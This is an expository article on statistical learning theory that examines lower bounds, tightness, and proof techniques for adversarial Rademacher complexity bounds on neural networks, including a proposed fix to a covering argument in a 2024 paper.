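# Lower bounds and tightness of adversarial complexity bounds for neural networks

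## The robust generalization gap and what it means for a bound to be tight

A small change to an image, often too small for a person to notice, can make a neural network misclassify it with high confidence. Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which an attack algorithm searches for a damaging change to each training image and the network learns from the changed images. This works well on the training images but much less well on new ones. Yin, Ramchandran and Bartlett (2018) motivate *Rademacher Complexity for Adversarially Robust Generalization* with the example of a ResNet, a standard image-classification network. After adversarial training on the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, it classified about 96% of the attacked training images correctly but only 47% of the attacked test images. Later methods have narrowed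 this gap but not closed it. Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks*, put the newer results at around 80% on training data and 60% on test data.

Complexity bounds are one attempt to explain the difference. Each is a theorem that gives an upper bound on the gap for every network in some class at once. The bound depends on the number of samples $n$, the input dimension $d$, the width $h$ and depth $l$ of the network, the size of its weights and the strength of the attack. An upper bound can be far too high, and a lower bound is needed to tell whether it is. Lower bounds in this field concern several different quantities.

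### Robust loss and robust gap

Suppose data points $(x,y)$, an input and its label, come from an unknown distribution, and write $\ell(f(x),y)$ for the loss of a network $f$ on one of them. The adversary may replace $x$ by any input within distance $\epsilon$. The robust loss is the worst outcome:

$$\tilde\ell(f(x),y)=\max_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon}\ell(f(x'),y).$$

The index $p$ determines the shape of the ball. With $p=2$, the distance is Euclidean. With $p=\infty$, the adversary may move each coordinate independently by up to $\epsilon$. Xiao and colleagues use $p=\infty$ in their experiments, with $\epsilon=8/255$, or about eight steps on a pixel's 256-level brightness scale.

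Write $\tilde R(f)$ for the expected robust loss on new data and $\tilde R_n(f)$ for the average robust loss on the $n$ training points. The robust generalization gap of $f$ is

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)=\mathbb E\big[\tilde\ell(f(x),y)\big]-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\tilde\ell(f(x_i),y_i).$$

For a deep network, even the training average is hard to compute because it requires maximizing a function with many separate peaks. Experimenters instead use an attack, commonly projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes small steps to increase the loss while staying inside the ball. An attack can miss the worst input, so the measured robust errors may be lower than the true ones.

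### Fitting random signs

For one network chosen before anyone sees the data, the gap is ordinary sampling error and shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$. Training spoils this, since it picks the network with the sample in hand, and a rich enough class may contain a network that happens to suit this sample and no other. Rademacher complexity measures how much room a class leaves for such accidents. Assign each data point a random sign $\sigma_i$, $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and ask how well the best function $g$ in the class $\mathcal G$ can line up with the signs:

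$$\mathcal R_S(\mathcal G)=\frac1n\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i\,g(x_i,y_i)\Big].$$

Koltchinskii (2006) gives the intuition in *Local Rademacher complexities and oracle inequalities in risk minimization* that the Rademacher signs are pure noise, and a class with a function that fits noise well is likely to overfit.

On unperturbed inputs, this average is the standard Rademacher complexity. The adversarial Rademacher complexity (ARC) is the same average for the functions that result after the adversary chooses the worst input in each ball. The adversary's choice depends on the function and the label, but not on the random signs.

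The difference already appears with two inputs, $x_1=1$ and $x_2=-1$, both labeled $+1$, and the functions $f(x)=wx$ with $|w|\le1$. Without an adversary, the signed sum is $w(\sigma_1-\sigma_2)$. An adversary with $\epsilon=0.5$ lowers each output by $0.5|w|$, so the outputs become $w-0.5|w|$ and $-w-0.5|w|$.

| Signs $(\sigma_1,\sigma_2)$ | Largest sum, unperturbed | Largest sum, after the adversary |
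|---|---|---|
| $(+,+)$ | 0 | 0 |
| $(+,-)$ | 2 | 2 |
| $(-,+)$ | 2 | 2 |
| $(-,-)$ | 0 | 1 |
| Average, divided by $n=2$ | 0.5 | 0.625 |

The increase comes entirely from the last sign pattern. The adversary lowers both outputs, so a function with large $|w|$ now correlates with two minus signs. With two plus signs, the same shift would reduce the correlation, but the supremum is then attained at $w=0$.

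### The theorem that links complexity to the gap

Let the loss take values between 0 and $C$, and let $\tilde{\mathcal L}$ be the class of robust losses of all networks under consideration. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the sample, every network $f$ in the class satisfies

$$\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\;\le\;2\,\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal L})+3C\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

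Xiao and colleagues use this form. Yin and colleagues multiply the complexity term by an extra factor for the range of the loss, which makes no difference when that range is $[0,1]$.

The proof starts from the worst gap over the class. Replacing one of the $n$ data points changes this gap by at most $C/n$, so it stays close to its average over samples. To bound that average, the proof replaces the expectation with the average over a second, imaginary sample, which turns the gap into a difference between two sample averages. Both samples have the same distribution, so randomly swapping their $i$-th points puts a random sign in front of the $i$-th difference without changing the result on average. Splitting each difference into its two terms gives the factor 2. The constant 3 in the last term partly comes from replacing the average complexity, which the argument produces first, with the complexity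 on the actual sample. *Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025), a version of the argument that a computer can check, states the swapping step as a separate theorem and treats it as central to the method.

The classical theorem applies to any bounded function of $x$ and $y$, including a robust loss, so all the difficulty of the adversarial setting is in estimating ARC. With $\delta=0.01$ and $n=50{,}000$, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the confidence term is only about 0.022. For the theorem to allow a gap of 49 points, nearly all of that gap has to come from the complexity term.

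### Norms, margins and the ramp loss

The networks in question have the form

$$f(x)=W_l\,\rho\big(W_{l-1}\,\rho(\cdots\rho(W_1x)\cdots)\big),\qquad \|W_j\|\le M_j,$$

where $\rho$ is a fixed activation function that acts on each coordinate, such as the ReLU, $\max\{t,0\}$. A norm-based bound contains the product $M_1\cdots M_l$, and its meaning depends on the norm. The Frobenius norm is the root of the summed squares of the entries, the spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix stretches a vector, and the entrywise $l_1$ norm is the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For the $h\times h$ identity matrix these are $\sqrt h$, $1$ and $h$. So a bound with no visible width factor may still carry one inside its norms.

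The three norms also define nested classes. The spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm, which never exceeds the entrywise $l_1$ norm, so for the same limits $M_j$ the spectral class is the largest and the $l_1$ class the smallest. A class is at least as complex as any class it contains, so an upper bound for the spectral class also holds for both smaller classes. Extending a lower bound from the spectral class to the smaller ones requires a separate argument.

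With two labels, $+1$ and $-1$, the margin of $f$ at a data point is $yf(x)$, which is positive exactly when the sign of the output is right. With more labels it is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the others. The margin class, $\tilde{\mathcal F}$, consists of the worst-case margins, $\min_{\|x'-x\|_p\le\epsilon}yf(x')$ in the two-label case, and it is the class in the right-hand column of the table above. The loss class $\tilde{\mathcal L}$ consists of the bounded losses computed from those margins. Both papers use the ramp loss for several labels:

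$$\phi_\gamma(t)=\begin{cases}1&t\le0\\1-t/\gamma&0<t<\gamma\\0&t\ge\gamma.\end{cases}$$

The ramp loss is at least 1 wherever the classifier errs and is 0 wherever the margin reaches $\gamma$. The theorem therefore bounds the robust test error by the sum of the share of training points whose worst-case margin is $\gamma$ or less, $2\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal L})$, and the confidence term. A larger $\gamma$ makes the ramp less steep and lowers the available complexity bounds, but more training points then count as failures.

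A result of Ledoux and Talagrand, the contraction inequality, connects the two classes. The ramp has slope at most $1/\gamma$, and passing a class through a function of bounded slope cannot raise its complexity by more than that slope. In the two-label case

$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal L})\le\frac1\gamma\,\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal F}).$$

### Tight with respect to what

One can ask, to begin with, whether an upper bound on ARC matches ARC itself. Xiao and colleagues prove, by a covering argument, that for Frobenius limits $M_j$, inputs of norm at most $B$, $p\le2$ and an activation of slope at most 1, ARC is at most of order

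$$\frac{(B+\epsilon)\,h\sqrt{l\log l}\;\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

The lower bound has the same form as the upper bound but lacks the factor $h\sqrt{l\log l}$, which is about 4,800 for ten layers of width 1,000, ignoring constants. The upper bound is therefore tight in $n$, $B+\epsilon$ and the product of norms, meaning that no equally general bound can avoid depending on these quantities. Whether the dependence on width and depth is also necessary remains open.

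Knowing ARC exactly would still leave the question of whether ARC matches the largest gap in the class. Here a general theorem helps. The swapping argument also runs backwards, and Koltchinskii states both directions. For losses between 0 and 1 they combine into

$$\frac12\Big(\mathbb E\,\mathcal R^{\pm}_S(\tilde{\mathcal L})-\frac1{\sqrt n}\Big)\;\le\;\mathbb E\,\sup_f\big|\tilde R(f)-\tilde R_n(f)\big|\;\le\;2\,\mathbb E\,\mathcal R^{\pm}_S(\tilde{\mathcal L}),$$

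where $\mathcal R^\pm_S$ has absolute value bars around the signed sum and $\mathbb E$ averages over samples. Up to a factor of 4 and the correction $1/\sqrt n$, the complexity of the loss class is the expected worst deviation between training loss and true loss. Yin and colleagues rely on this result, leaving out the correction, when they call Rademacher complexity a tight bound for uniform convergence, the rate at which training and true losses approach each other across a whole class.

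The correction can matter. A class whose only member is the constant loss 1 has a gap of exactly zero, but its complexity with absolute values is about $0.8/\sqrt n$ because random signs rarely cancel completely. Norm-based bounds are also of order $1/\sqrt n$, so the reverse inequality is informative only when the complexity of the loss class is $C/\sqrt n$ with $C$ comfortably larger than 1.

The absolute values also matter because they count deviations in both directions, so the worst deviation might belong to a network that does better on new data than on its training data. *Lean Formalization* separates the absolute-value version from the one-sided version for this sort of reason, and provides lemmas for moving between them. If the class contains the zero function, which Xiao and colleagues assume of their loss class, the two versions differ by at most a factor of 2, since flipping all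 the random signs leaves their distribution unchanged.

Practitioners want a third kind of tightness, in which the bound matches the gap of the one network that training produced. No reverse inequality guarantees this, so a bound that is tight in either of the other senses can still be a very poor estimate for the trained network. A class defined by weight norms may include a network that has memorised the training set and fails everywhere else, and a uniform bound must hold for that network even if training would never produce it. Dupuis, Viallard and colleagues (2024), in *Uniform Generalization Bounds on Data-Dependent Hypothesis Sets via PAC-Bayesian Theory*, recall a 2019 argument by Nagarajan and Kolter that even the tightest uniform bound over a class fixed independently of the sample may be vacuous, meaning that it may exceed 1 as a bound on an error rate. Yin and colleagues are more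 hopeful and write that Rademacher complexity can be tight for generalization error "in many settings", but they give no theorem for that half of the claim.

### For every dataset, or for some dataset

Lower bounds on ARC also differ in their quantifiers. Yin and colleagues prove lower bounds for linear classifiers and for ReLU networks that hold on every sample. Xiao and colleagues prove that their lower bound holds for some activation function and some dataset. Their proof uses the identity activation, which reduces the network to a single linear map, and a dataset whose inputs all have the same norm.

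The matching upper bound covers every activation of slope at most 1 and every dataset within norm $B$, so an existence result of this kind needs only one bad case to show that no factor can be dropped from a statement that general. It gives no information about ReLU networks on photographs, where the true complexity could be far smaller. Ruling out an improvement there requires a lower bound for ReLU that holds for all data, or at least for data of that kind. These stronger lower bounds usually have a drawback. Yin and colleagues' lower bound for networks, for example, contains the total size of the actual inputs, $\|X\|_F$, where $X$ is the matrix of training inputs, rather than a worst-case norm, so it shrinks when the data are small.

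### From margins to losses

The lower bounds in both papers concern the margin class, whereas the theorem on the gap and its reverse concern the loss class. Contraction only bounds the complexity of the losses from above by that of the margins, so the loss complexity can be small even when the margin complexity is large.

In the two-point example, raising the radius from $0.5$ to $2$ increases the ARC of the margin class from 0.625 to 1, while the ARC of the loss class falls to 0. The ball around each input now contains 0, so the worst-case margins, $w-2|w|$ and $-w-2|w|$, are never positive. The four largest sums become 0, 2, 2 and 4, which gives the margin class its ARC of 1. But every function in the class now has ramp loss 1 at both points, so the loss class on this sample is a single constant, and its ARC is 0. If all the data lie within distance 2 of the origin, the robust gap is also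 0, but only because every classifier fails everywhere. Xiao and colleagues found the same in a normally trained network, which had a robust error of 100% on both training and test images.

A lower bound for the margins would carry over to the losses if every worst-case margin fell on the sloping part of the ramp, where the loss is a straight-line function of the margin. Classes defined by norms never satisfy this condition, because if such a class contains $f$, it also contains $-f$, and the two cannot both have a positive worst-case margin at the same point. At least one of the two margins therefore falls on the flat part of the ramp.

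Xiao and colleagues state their upper bound for the loss class and their lower bound for the margin class, so the two do not bound the same quantity. But the proof of the upper bound requires only a loss with bounded slope, so choosing $\phi(t)=-t$ gives an upper bound for the margin class too. The upper and lower bounds for the margin class therefore differ by a factor of $h\sqrt{l\log l}$, though the lower bound proves nothing about the loss class.

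The lower bound could not hold for the losses in general, because the complexity of the loss class is capped. If every function takes values in $[0,1]$, the signed sum is at most the number of plus signs, which is $n/2$ on average, so the complexity never exceeds $1/2$. (With absolute values the cap is slightly higher, by at most $1/(2\sqrt n)$.) The complexity of the margin class has no cap and grows in proportion to the product of the $M_j$. Once the complexity of the loss class reaches $1/2$, the theorem bounds the gap by 1 plus the confidence term, which is vacuous because the gap can never exceed 1.

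Large networks can reach the cap. A class that can fit any labelling of the training inputs can also be right on any chosen subset of them and wrong on the rest, so the Rademacher complexity of its zero-one losses (1 for an error, 0 otherwise) is exactly $1/2$. Neural networks do fit random labels, and Dupuis and colleagues give this as the reason Rademacher complexity over vast classes is too large to explain observed generalization. Restricting the weight norms can bring the complexity back below the cap.

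The ResNet's robust error was about 4% on the training images and 53% on the test images. If we take these measurements at face value and use the confidence term of 0.022, any class that was fixed before training and contains this network must have an ARC of at least 0.23 for its robust zero-one losses, unless the training sample was among the 1% for which the theorem's bound can fail. The theorem guarantees a test error below 100% only if the ARC is under 0.47. An upper bound on the ARC is therefore useful for this network only if it is at most about twice the minimum of 0.23.

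## Where width, depth and dimension enter the upper bounds

Xiao and colleagues' upper bound for deep networks exceeds their lower bound by a factor of $h\sqrt{l\log l}$. This factor may reflect the richness of the networks or a loose step in the proof. Three other upper bounds on ARC replace it with $\sqrt{hd}$, roughly $\sqrt d$, or only logarithms of width and dimension, and each of these factors comes from an identifiable step in the proof. All four proofs face the same initial difficulty.

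### The worst input depends on every layer

Proofs for unperturbed inputs handle a network one layer at a time. Once the first $j-1$ weight matrices are fixed, the inputs to layer $j$ are $n$ known vectors, and we only have to measure how many different outputs layer $j$ can produce on them. Covering arguments and layer peeling both work this way. Layer peeling removes the last layer and bounds the complexity of what remains.

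With an adversary, the input vectors are not known in advance, because the worst input in the ball around $x_i$ depends on all of $W_1,\dots,W_l$. Changing the last layer can therefore change the input to the first. Xiao and colleagues point out two places where the usual argument fails. First, two networks with nearly equal weights may have different worst inputs, so comparing their robust losses means comparing two functions at two different points. Second, the step from $l-1$ layers to $l$ layers fails because the worst inputs for the first $l-1$ layers alone are generally not the worst inputs for the whole network.

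A formula for the worst input would remove the difficulty. Such a formula exists for a linear classifier $f(x)=w\cdot x$, where the adversary lowers the margin by exactly $\epsilon$ times a norm of $w$ (the Euclidean norm when $p=2$), whatever $x$ is. No such formula is known for deep networks, so the earliest papers used surrogate losses that contain no maximum. Their bounds therefore apply to the complexity of the surrogate loss rather than the adversarial loss.

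### One input for two networks

What made progress possible is a short lemma that compares two networks without knowing either worst input. Let $g_1$ and $g_2$ be the losses of two networks as functions of the input, with the label held fixed, and let $\tilde g_1(x)$ and $\tilde g_2(x)$ be their maxima over the ball around $x$. Then the ball contains a point $\bar x$ with

$$|\tilde g_1(x)-\tilde g_2(x)|\le|g_1(\bar x)-g_2(\bar x)|.$$

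For the proof, suppose $\tilde g_1(x)\ge\tilde g_2(x)$; otherwise exchange the names. Let $\bar x$ be the point where $g_1$ reaches its maximum. Since $g_2(\bar x)$ cannot exceed the maximum of $g_2$,

$$0\le\tilde g_1(x)-\tilde g_2(x)=g_1(\bar x)-\tilde g_2(x)\le g_1(\bar x)-g_2(\bar x).$$

Xiao and colleagues call $\bar x$ an intermediate adversarial example. The proof needs the maximum to exist, which it does for continuous losses on a closed ball. For margins, where the adversary minimizes, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

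The choice of $\bar x$ matters, as a small example shows. Take $x=1$ with label $+1$, $\epsilon=0.5$, and the functions $x\mapsto x$ and $x\mapsto-x$. The first function has a worst-case margin of $0.5$, at input $0.5$, and the second has a worst-case margin of $-1.5$, at input $1.5$, so the margins differ by 2. The functions differ by 3 at $\bar x=1.5$, so the inequality holds there, but they differ by 1 at $0.5$, so it fails there.

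The lemma removes the maximum, but $\bar x$ still depends on both networks. To approximate a network's robust loss, it is therefore enough to find a second network that is close to it at every point of every ball. The four proofs differ in how they find this second network and in how this affects their bounds.

### From a cover to a complexity bound

The payment is a covering number. Suppose a finite set of $N(\zeta)$ functions comes within $\zeta$ of every function in the class, where the distance is the root mean square difference over the training points. A finite class of $N$ functions with values in $[-1,1]$ has Rademacher complexity at most $\sqrt{2\log N/n}$, so richer covers cost more, but only through the root of a logarithm. Dudley's integral adds up this cost over finer and finer covers. For losses in $[0,1]$, and a class that contains the zero function, Xiao, Sun and colleagues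 (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, use a form equivalent to

$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal L})\le\inf_{\alpha>0}\Big(4\alpha+\frac{12}{\sqrt n}\int_\alpha^1\sqrt{\log N(\zeta)}\,d\zeta\Big).$$

(Jiancong Xiao is the first author of both this paper and the 2026 paper on deep networks, which had an early version in 2022.) Every factor of width, depth or dimension in the bounds below comes from $\log N(\zeta)$. The losses have slope 1 unless stated otherwise; a ramp loss of slope $1/\gamma$ divides the final bounds by $\gamma$.

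### Counting the weights

The most direct way to make two networks close everywhere is to make their weights close. For each layer, Xiao and colleagues choose a finite set of matrices such that every permitted $W_j$ lies within $t_j$ of one of them in Frobenius norm. They then replace each of the network's matrices with a nearby one from its layer's set, one layer at a time.

Let $\tilde B$ be the largest Euclidean norm of any perturbed input, which is at most $B+\epsilon$ when $p\le2$. The activation has slope at most 1 and maps 0 to 0, so the vector that arrives at layer $j$ has length at most $\tilde B\prod_{k<j}M_k$. Exchanging $W_j$ moves the output of that layer by at most $t_j$ times this length, and the later layers stretch the difference by at most $\prod_{k>j}M_k$. Adding up the $l$ exchanges gives

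$$|f(x')-f'(x')|\le\tilde B\prod_kM_k\,\sum_{j=1}^l\frac{t_j}{M_j}$$

for every input $x'$ of length at most $\tilde B$. It makes no difference that $\bar x$ depends on both networks, because $\bar x$ is one of these inputs.

To keep the total error below $\zeta$, the proof allots each layer an equal share of $\zeta/l$. Matrices of size $h_j\times h_{j-1}$ form a space of dimension $h_jh_{j-1}$, and a ball of radius $M_j$ in that space has a cover of at most $(3M_j/t_j)^{h_jh_{j-1}}$ points. Multiplying over the layers,

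$$\log N(\zeta)\le\Big(\sum_{j=1}^lh_jh_{j-1}\Big)\log\frac{3l\,\tilde B\prod_kM_k}{\zeta}.$$

The sum in front is the number of weights. It is at most $lh^2$, whose square root gives the factor $h\sqrt l$ in the final bound. The factor $\sqrt{\log l}$ comes from the equal shares, since each layer of a deeper network must be covered more finely. The product of norms and $\tilde B$ set the scale of the integral.

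This bound depends on the input dimension $d$, because $h$ is the largest of $d$ and the layer widths. The factor of 4,800 given earlier for ten layers of width 1,000 therefore holds only for inputs with at most 1,000 coordinates. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072, which raises $h\sqrt{l\log l}$ to about 14,700. The unsimplified expression, the square root of the number of weights multiplied by $\sqrt{\log(3l)}$, is about 6,100 for the same network with a single output. With several labels, the last layer's width is the number of classes, which therefore also enters the bound through the number of weights. For $p>2$ the bound has a further factor of $d^{1/2-1/p}$, which comes from the length of the perturbed inputs, not from the cover.

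The choice of norm has little effect on the count. A ball in any norm on an $m$-dimensional space has a cover of at most $(3M/t)^m$ points in that same norm, so the proof also works with spectral norms throughout and gives the same factor multiplied by a product of spectral norms. *Bridging the Gap* quotes the earlier version of the result in operator norms, which include the spectral norm. Xiao and colleagues prove a version for the largest row sum of absolute values, also with a factor of the square root of the number of weights. A smaller factor requires fewer free parameters. For instance, if every matrix has rank at most $r$, roughly $2rh$ numbers describe each one instead of $h^2$, and *Bridging the Gap* gives a width factor of $\sqrt{rh}$.

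Xiao and colleagues describe their theorem as the first bound on the ARC of deep networks. Earlier work had already covered the weights to get an adversarial bound. *Theoretical Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2018) covers a deep network's weight matrices in Frobenius norm and takes the number of points per layer to be at most $(3b/u)^{W^2}$, for norm limit $b$, accuracy $u$ and width $W$. The exponent $W^2$ is the same parameter count.

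### Two layers, where the worst input is partly known

Two years after that paper, Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, bounded the ARC of networks with one hidden layer without a surrogate. Their networks have the form $f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^hu_j\,\rho(w_j\cdot x)$, with $\sum_j|u_j|\le\Lambda$ and $\|w_j\|\le W$ for each hidden neuron. For Euclidean limits on the $w_j$ and $p\le2$, their bound on the margin class is

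$$\frac{W\Lambda(B+\epsilon)}{\sqrt n}\Big(1+\sqrt{d(h+1)\log36}\Big),$$

where $h$ now counts hidden neurons only. The network has $dh+h$ weights, so $\sqrt{d(h+1)}$ is again close to the root of the number of weights.

For ReLU networks, these limits on the weights describe the same functions as Frobenius limits. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weight by the same number doesn't change the function, so the limits restrict the function only through the products $|u_j|\,\|w_j\|$. A network can be rescaled to meet the limits exactly when these products sum to at most $W\Lambda$ or, for Frobenius limits, $M_1M_2$. (In the Frobenius case, one direction is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and the other follows from splitting each product evenly between the two layers.) The two-layer theorem and the deep theorem with $l=2$ can therefore be compared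 directly, and both give $\sqrt{dh}$.

Xiao and colleagues nevertheless call their bound strictly tighter, because they quote the older one with an extra $\sqrt{\log n}$. The extra logarithm may come from an inconsistency in the 2020 paper, where the theorem contains $\log36$ but the same term appears in the later discussion as $\log(9n)$. The two bounds have the same order if the theorem is right as printed; otherwise, the newer proof removes the logarithm.

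Awasthi and colleagues call the dependence on the number of neurons "problematic" and try to avoid it by describing the attack itself. For ReLU networks, they show that the best attack uses the whole radius whenever the input has norm at least $\epsilon$ or $h<d$. For a Euclidean ball, they also give an explicit formula for this attack in terms of which neurons are positive, zero or negative at the attacked point. They group training points that share this pattern, and within a group the network behaves much like a linear function. Their second theorem replaces the square root of the number of weights with $C^*_S\sqrt{\Pi^*_S}$, where $\Pi^*_S$ is the largest number of groups and $C^*_S$ is the number of ways the class can divide the sample into groups.

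They sketch an argument that, under some assumptions, $\Pi^*_S$ grows no faster than $h^{O(1/\epsilon^2)}$. They do not give a similar bound for $C^*_S$, which enters without a root and is probably the larger obstacle. The number of ways even a single neuron can divide $n$ points in general position grows like $n^{d-1}$ when $\epsilon$ is small, so the formula's value may still depend on dimension even though dimension does not appear in it explicitly.

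### Counting the perturbations

Mustafa, Lei and Kloft discretize the perturbations instead of the weights in *On the Generalization Analysis of Adversarial Learning* (2022), which *Bridging the Gap* summarizes. They choose a finite set of perturbations that comes close to every point in the ball of radius $\epsilon$, and add each one to every training input. The inputs in this enlarged sample are fixed, so the standard theory can cover the networks on it. If two networks agree to within $\zeta/2$ at every point of the enlarged sample, and the chosen perturbations are dense enough, their robust losses agree to within $\zeta$ on the original sample.

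Dimension enters because a ball in $d$ dimensions needs many points. At resolution $\tau$ it takes up to $(3\epsilon/\tau)^d$ perturbations, so the enlarged sample has about $n(3\epsilon/\tau)^d$ inputs. Standard covers that control the largest error over a sample grow only with the logarithm of the sample size, but here that logarithm is

$$\log n+d\log\frac{3\epsilon}{\tau}.$$

Dudley's integral takes a square root, so this gives a factor of $\sqrt d$. Depth enters through $\tau$, which must shrink as the network becomes more sensitive to its input. The sensitivity can be as large as the product of the norms, and if the norms exceed 1 by a fixed margin, the logarithm of that product grows in proportion to $l$. *Bridging the Gap* puts the combined extra factor at $\sqrt{ld}$ or more.

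Hidden width appears only in logarithms and inside the norms, so this bound suits wide networks with low-dimensional inputs. The proof needs a separate step to limit how fast the loss changes with the perturbation, which covering the weights does not. *Regularization for Adversarial Robust Learning* (2024) uses the same approach for a regularized form of adversarial training, and also measures the cover by its largest error rather than its average error.

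### Maurey's lemma and the entrywise $l_1$ norm

For unperturbed inputs, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky had already avoided both $h$ and $\sqrt d$ in 2017. They used Maurey's lemma on approximating an average with few terms. Let $u$ be a weighted average of vectors $v_1,\dots,v_N$, each of length at most $b$. Then for every positive integer $k$, some plain average of $k$ of these vectors, with repetitions allowed, lies within $b/\sqrt k$ of $u$.

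The usual proof draws $k$ of the vectors at random, using the weights of the average as probabilities. The mean of the draws has expectation $u$, and its expected squared distance from $u$ is at most $b^2/k$, so at least one outcome is within squared distance $b^2/k$ of $u$. There are at most $N^k$ outcomes, so these unweighted averages form a finite cover, and the logarithm of its size is at most $k\log N$.

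A matrix $W$ whose entries have absolute values summing to at most $a$ is a weighted average of $2dh$ very simple matrices, each with a single nonzero entry equal to $a$ or $-a$. (Here $W$ is $h\times d$.) In the standard proof the inputs to the layer form a fixed matrix $X$ with Frobenius norm at most $b$. Multiplying each simple matrix by $X$ gives a matrix of norm at most $ab$, and Maurey's lemma then covers all the products $WX$ to accuracy $\eta$ with log-size about

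$$\frac{a^2b^2}{\eta^2}\,\ln(2dh).$$

The number of entries, which appeared as the exponent $dh$ when covering the weights, is now inside a logarithm.

*Bridging the Gap* sets out to carry this over to robust losses. It defines a uniform cover of a set of matrices $\mathcal W$, with respect to a set of possible inputs $\mathcal X$, as a finite subset $\mathcal C$ such that for every $X$ in $\mathcal X$ the products $W'X$, with $W'$ in $\mathcal C$, cover the products $WX$. The proof takes a uniform cover of each layer, with $\mathcal X$ containing everything the adversary could send to that layer, and applies the lemma on intermediate adversarial examples. For spectral limits $s_j$ and entrywise $l_1$ limits $a_j$, the resulting bound on the robust gap has the order

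$$\frac{\tilde B\prod_js_j}{\sqrt n}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^l\Big(\frac{a_j}{s_j}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}$$

up to logarithms and the confidence term. Apart from $\tilde B$ in place of $B$, this is the first version of the 2017 bound for unperturbed inputs.

### The order of the quantifiers

The proof has a gap in its layer-by-layer step. For each $W$, this step needs a single $W'$ in the cover such that $W'X$ is close to $WX$ for every input $X$, but the definition lets $W'$ depend on $X$. The proof needs $W'$ to be fixed first because the intermediate adversarial example depends on both the original network and its approximation. Switching to a matrix that suits that input changes the approximating network, and with it the input.

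A one-layer example shows that the definition is too weak for the proof. The data is a single point at the origin of the plane with label $+1$, the perturbation set is a Euclidean ball of radius 1, and the functions are $x\mapsto w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|\le1$. The cover consists of $N$ evenly spaced vectors on the unit circle. For any fixed input $x$, their outputs run from about $-\|x\|$ to $\|x\|$ in steps of at most $2\pi/N$, so they satisfy the definition to any desired accuracy when $N$ is large enough. But every vector on the circle has a worst-case margin of $-1$, while $w=0$ has a worst-case margin of 0, so the distance between them is 1 however large $N$ is.

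As *Bridging the Gap* presents it, the construction from Maurey's lemma still has the problem, because the paper applies the lemma to $WX$ separately for each $X$, and the selected average may change with $X$. A second, smaller gap is that the proof assumes the approximating matrices satisfy the same spectral norm bounds as the originals, which a Maurey average may not. For example, when $k=1$ the average is a matrix with one nonzero entry, $\pm a_j$, so its spectral norm is $a_j$, which may be far above $s_j$. The printed covering theorem also omits a factor of $n$ and the squares that the final bound requires.

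None of this shows that the final bound is false, and a change in one step is enough to prove it.

### One cover for every input

The repair, which is not in *Bridging the Gap*, is to apply Maurey's lemma to $W$ itself and not to $WX$. The simple matrices with one entry $\pm a$ have Frobenius norm exactly $a$. So every $W$ with entrywise $l_1$ norm at most $a$ lies within $a/\sqrt k$, in Frobenius norm, of an average of $k$ of them. Choosing $k=\lceil a^2/t^2\rceil$ gives a cover of accuracy $t$ with log-size

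$$\Big\lceil\frac{a^2}{t^2}\Big\rceil\ln(2dh).$$

The matrix $W'$ now depends on $W$ alone, and for every input $x'$

$$\|Wx'-W'x'\|_2\le\|W-W'\|_F\,\|x'\|_2\le t\,\|x'\|_2.$$

The same $W'$ works for every input, including one that an adversary picks after seeing $W'$. Choosing $W'$ before the input does not require a larger cover. For a matrix of inputs with Frobenius norm at most $b$, setting $t=\eta/b$ gives the same log-size as the cover for one fixed $X$, which is $(ab/\eta)^2\ln(2dh)$ before rounding.

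Meeting the spectral limits takes one more step. The matrices with $l_1$ norm at most $a_j$ and spectral norm at most $s_j$ form a convex set, and projecting two points onto a convex set never increases the Frobenius distance between them. Replacing each $W'$ with its projection, the nearest matrix in the set, therefore keeps it within $t_j$ of $W$ and brings it under both limits. *On Achieving Optimal Adversarial Test Error* (2023) uses the same device to project a grid over a cube onto the ball inside. *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions* (2024) also uses Maurey's lemma in an adversarial problem, to cover the second-layer weights of a network.

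The rest follows the proof that counted weights, with spectral norms in the product. Exchanging the matrices one at a time gives an error of at most $\tilde B\prod_ks_k\sum_jt_j/s_j$ at every perturbed input, and by the lemma the robust losses differ by at most $1/\gamma$ times as much. What remains is to divide the permitted error $\zeta$ among the layers so as to minimize the total log-size, which is governed by $\sum_ja_j^2/t_j^2$. Equal shares are no longer best. The minimum has $t_j/s_j$ proportional to $(a_j/s_j)^{2/3}$, and

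$$\log N(\zeta)\le2\Big(\frac{\tilde B\prod_js_j}{\gamma\,\zeta}\Big)^2\Big(\sum_{j=1}^l\Big(\frac{a_j}{s_j}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^3\ln(2h^2).$$

The factor 2 accounts for rounding. If $t_j\ge a_j$, the zero matrix alone covers the layer, and otherwise rounding up at most doubles $a_j^2/t_j^2$. The exponents $2/3$ and $3/2$ in the final bound come from dividing the error among the layers in the way that minimizes the covering number bound.

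The root of this expression is proportional to $1/\zeta$, and its integral from $1/\sqrt n$ to 1 contributes $\frac12\ln n$. In the two-label case with the ramp loss, Dudley's integral gives

$$\mathcal R_S(\tilde{\mathcal L})\le\frac4{\sqrt n}+\frac{6\sqrt2\,\ln n}{\sqrt n}\cdot\frac{\tilde B\prod_js_j}{\gamma}\Big(\sum_{j=1}^l\Big(\frac{a_j}{s_j}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}\sqrt{\ln(2h^2)}.$$

This is the bound that *Bridging the Gap* claims, with its logarithms written out. The 2026 paper by Xiao and colleagues shares two authors with *Bridging the Gap* but does not cite it or discuss its bound. It is unclear whether a correction has appeared elsewhere.

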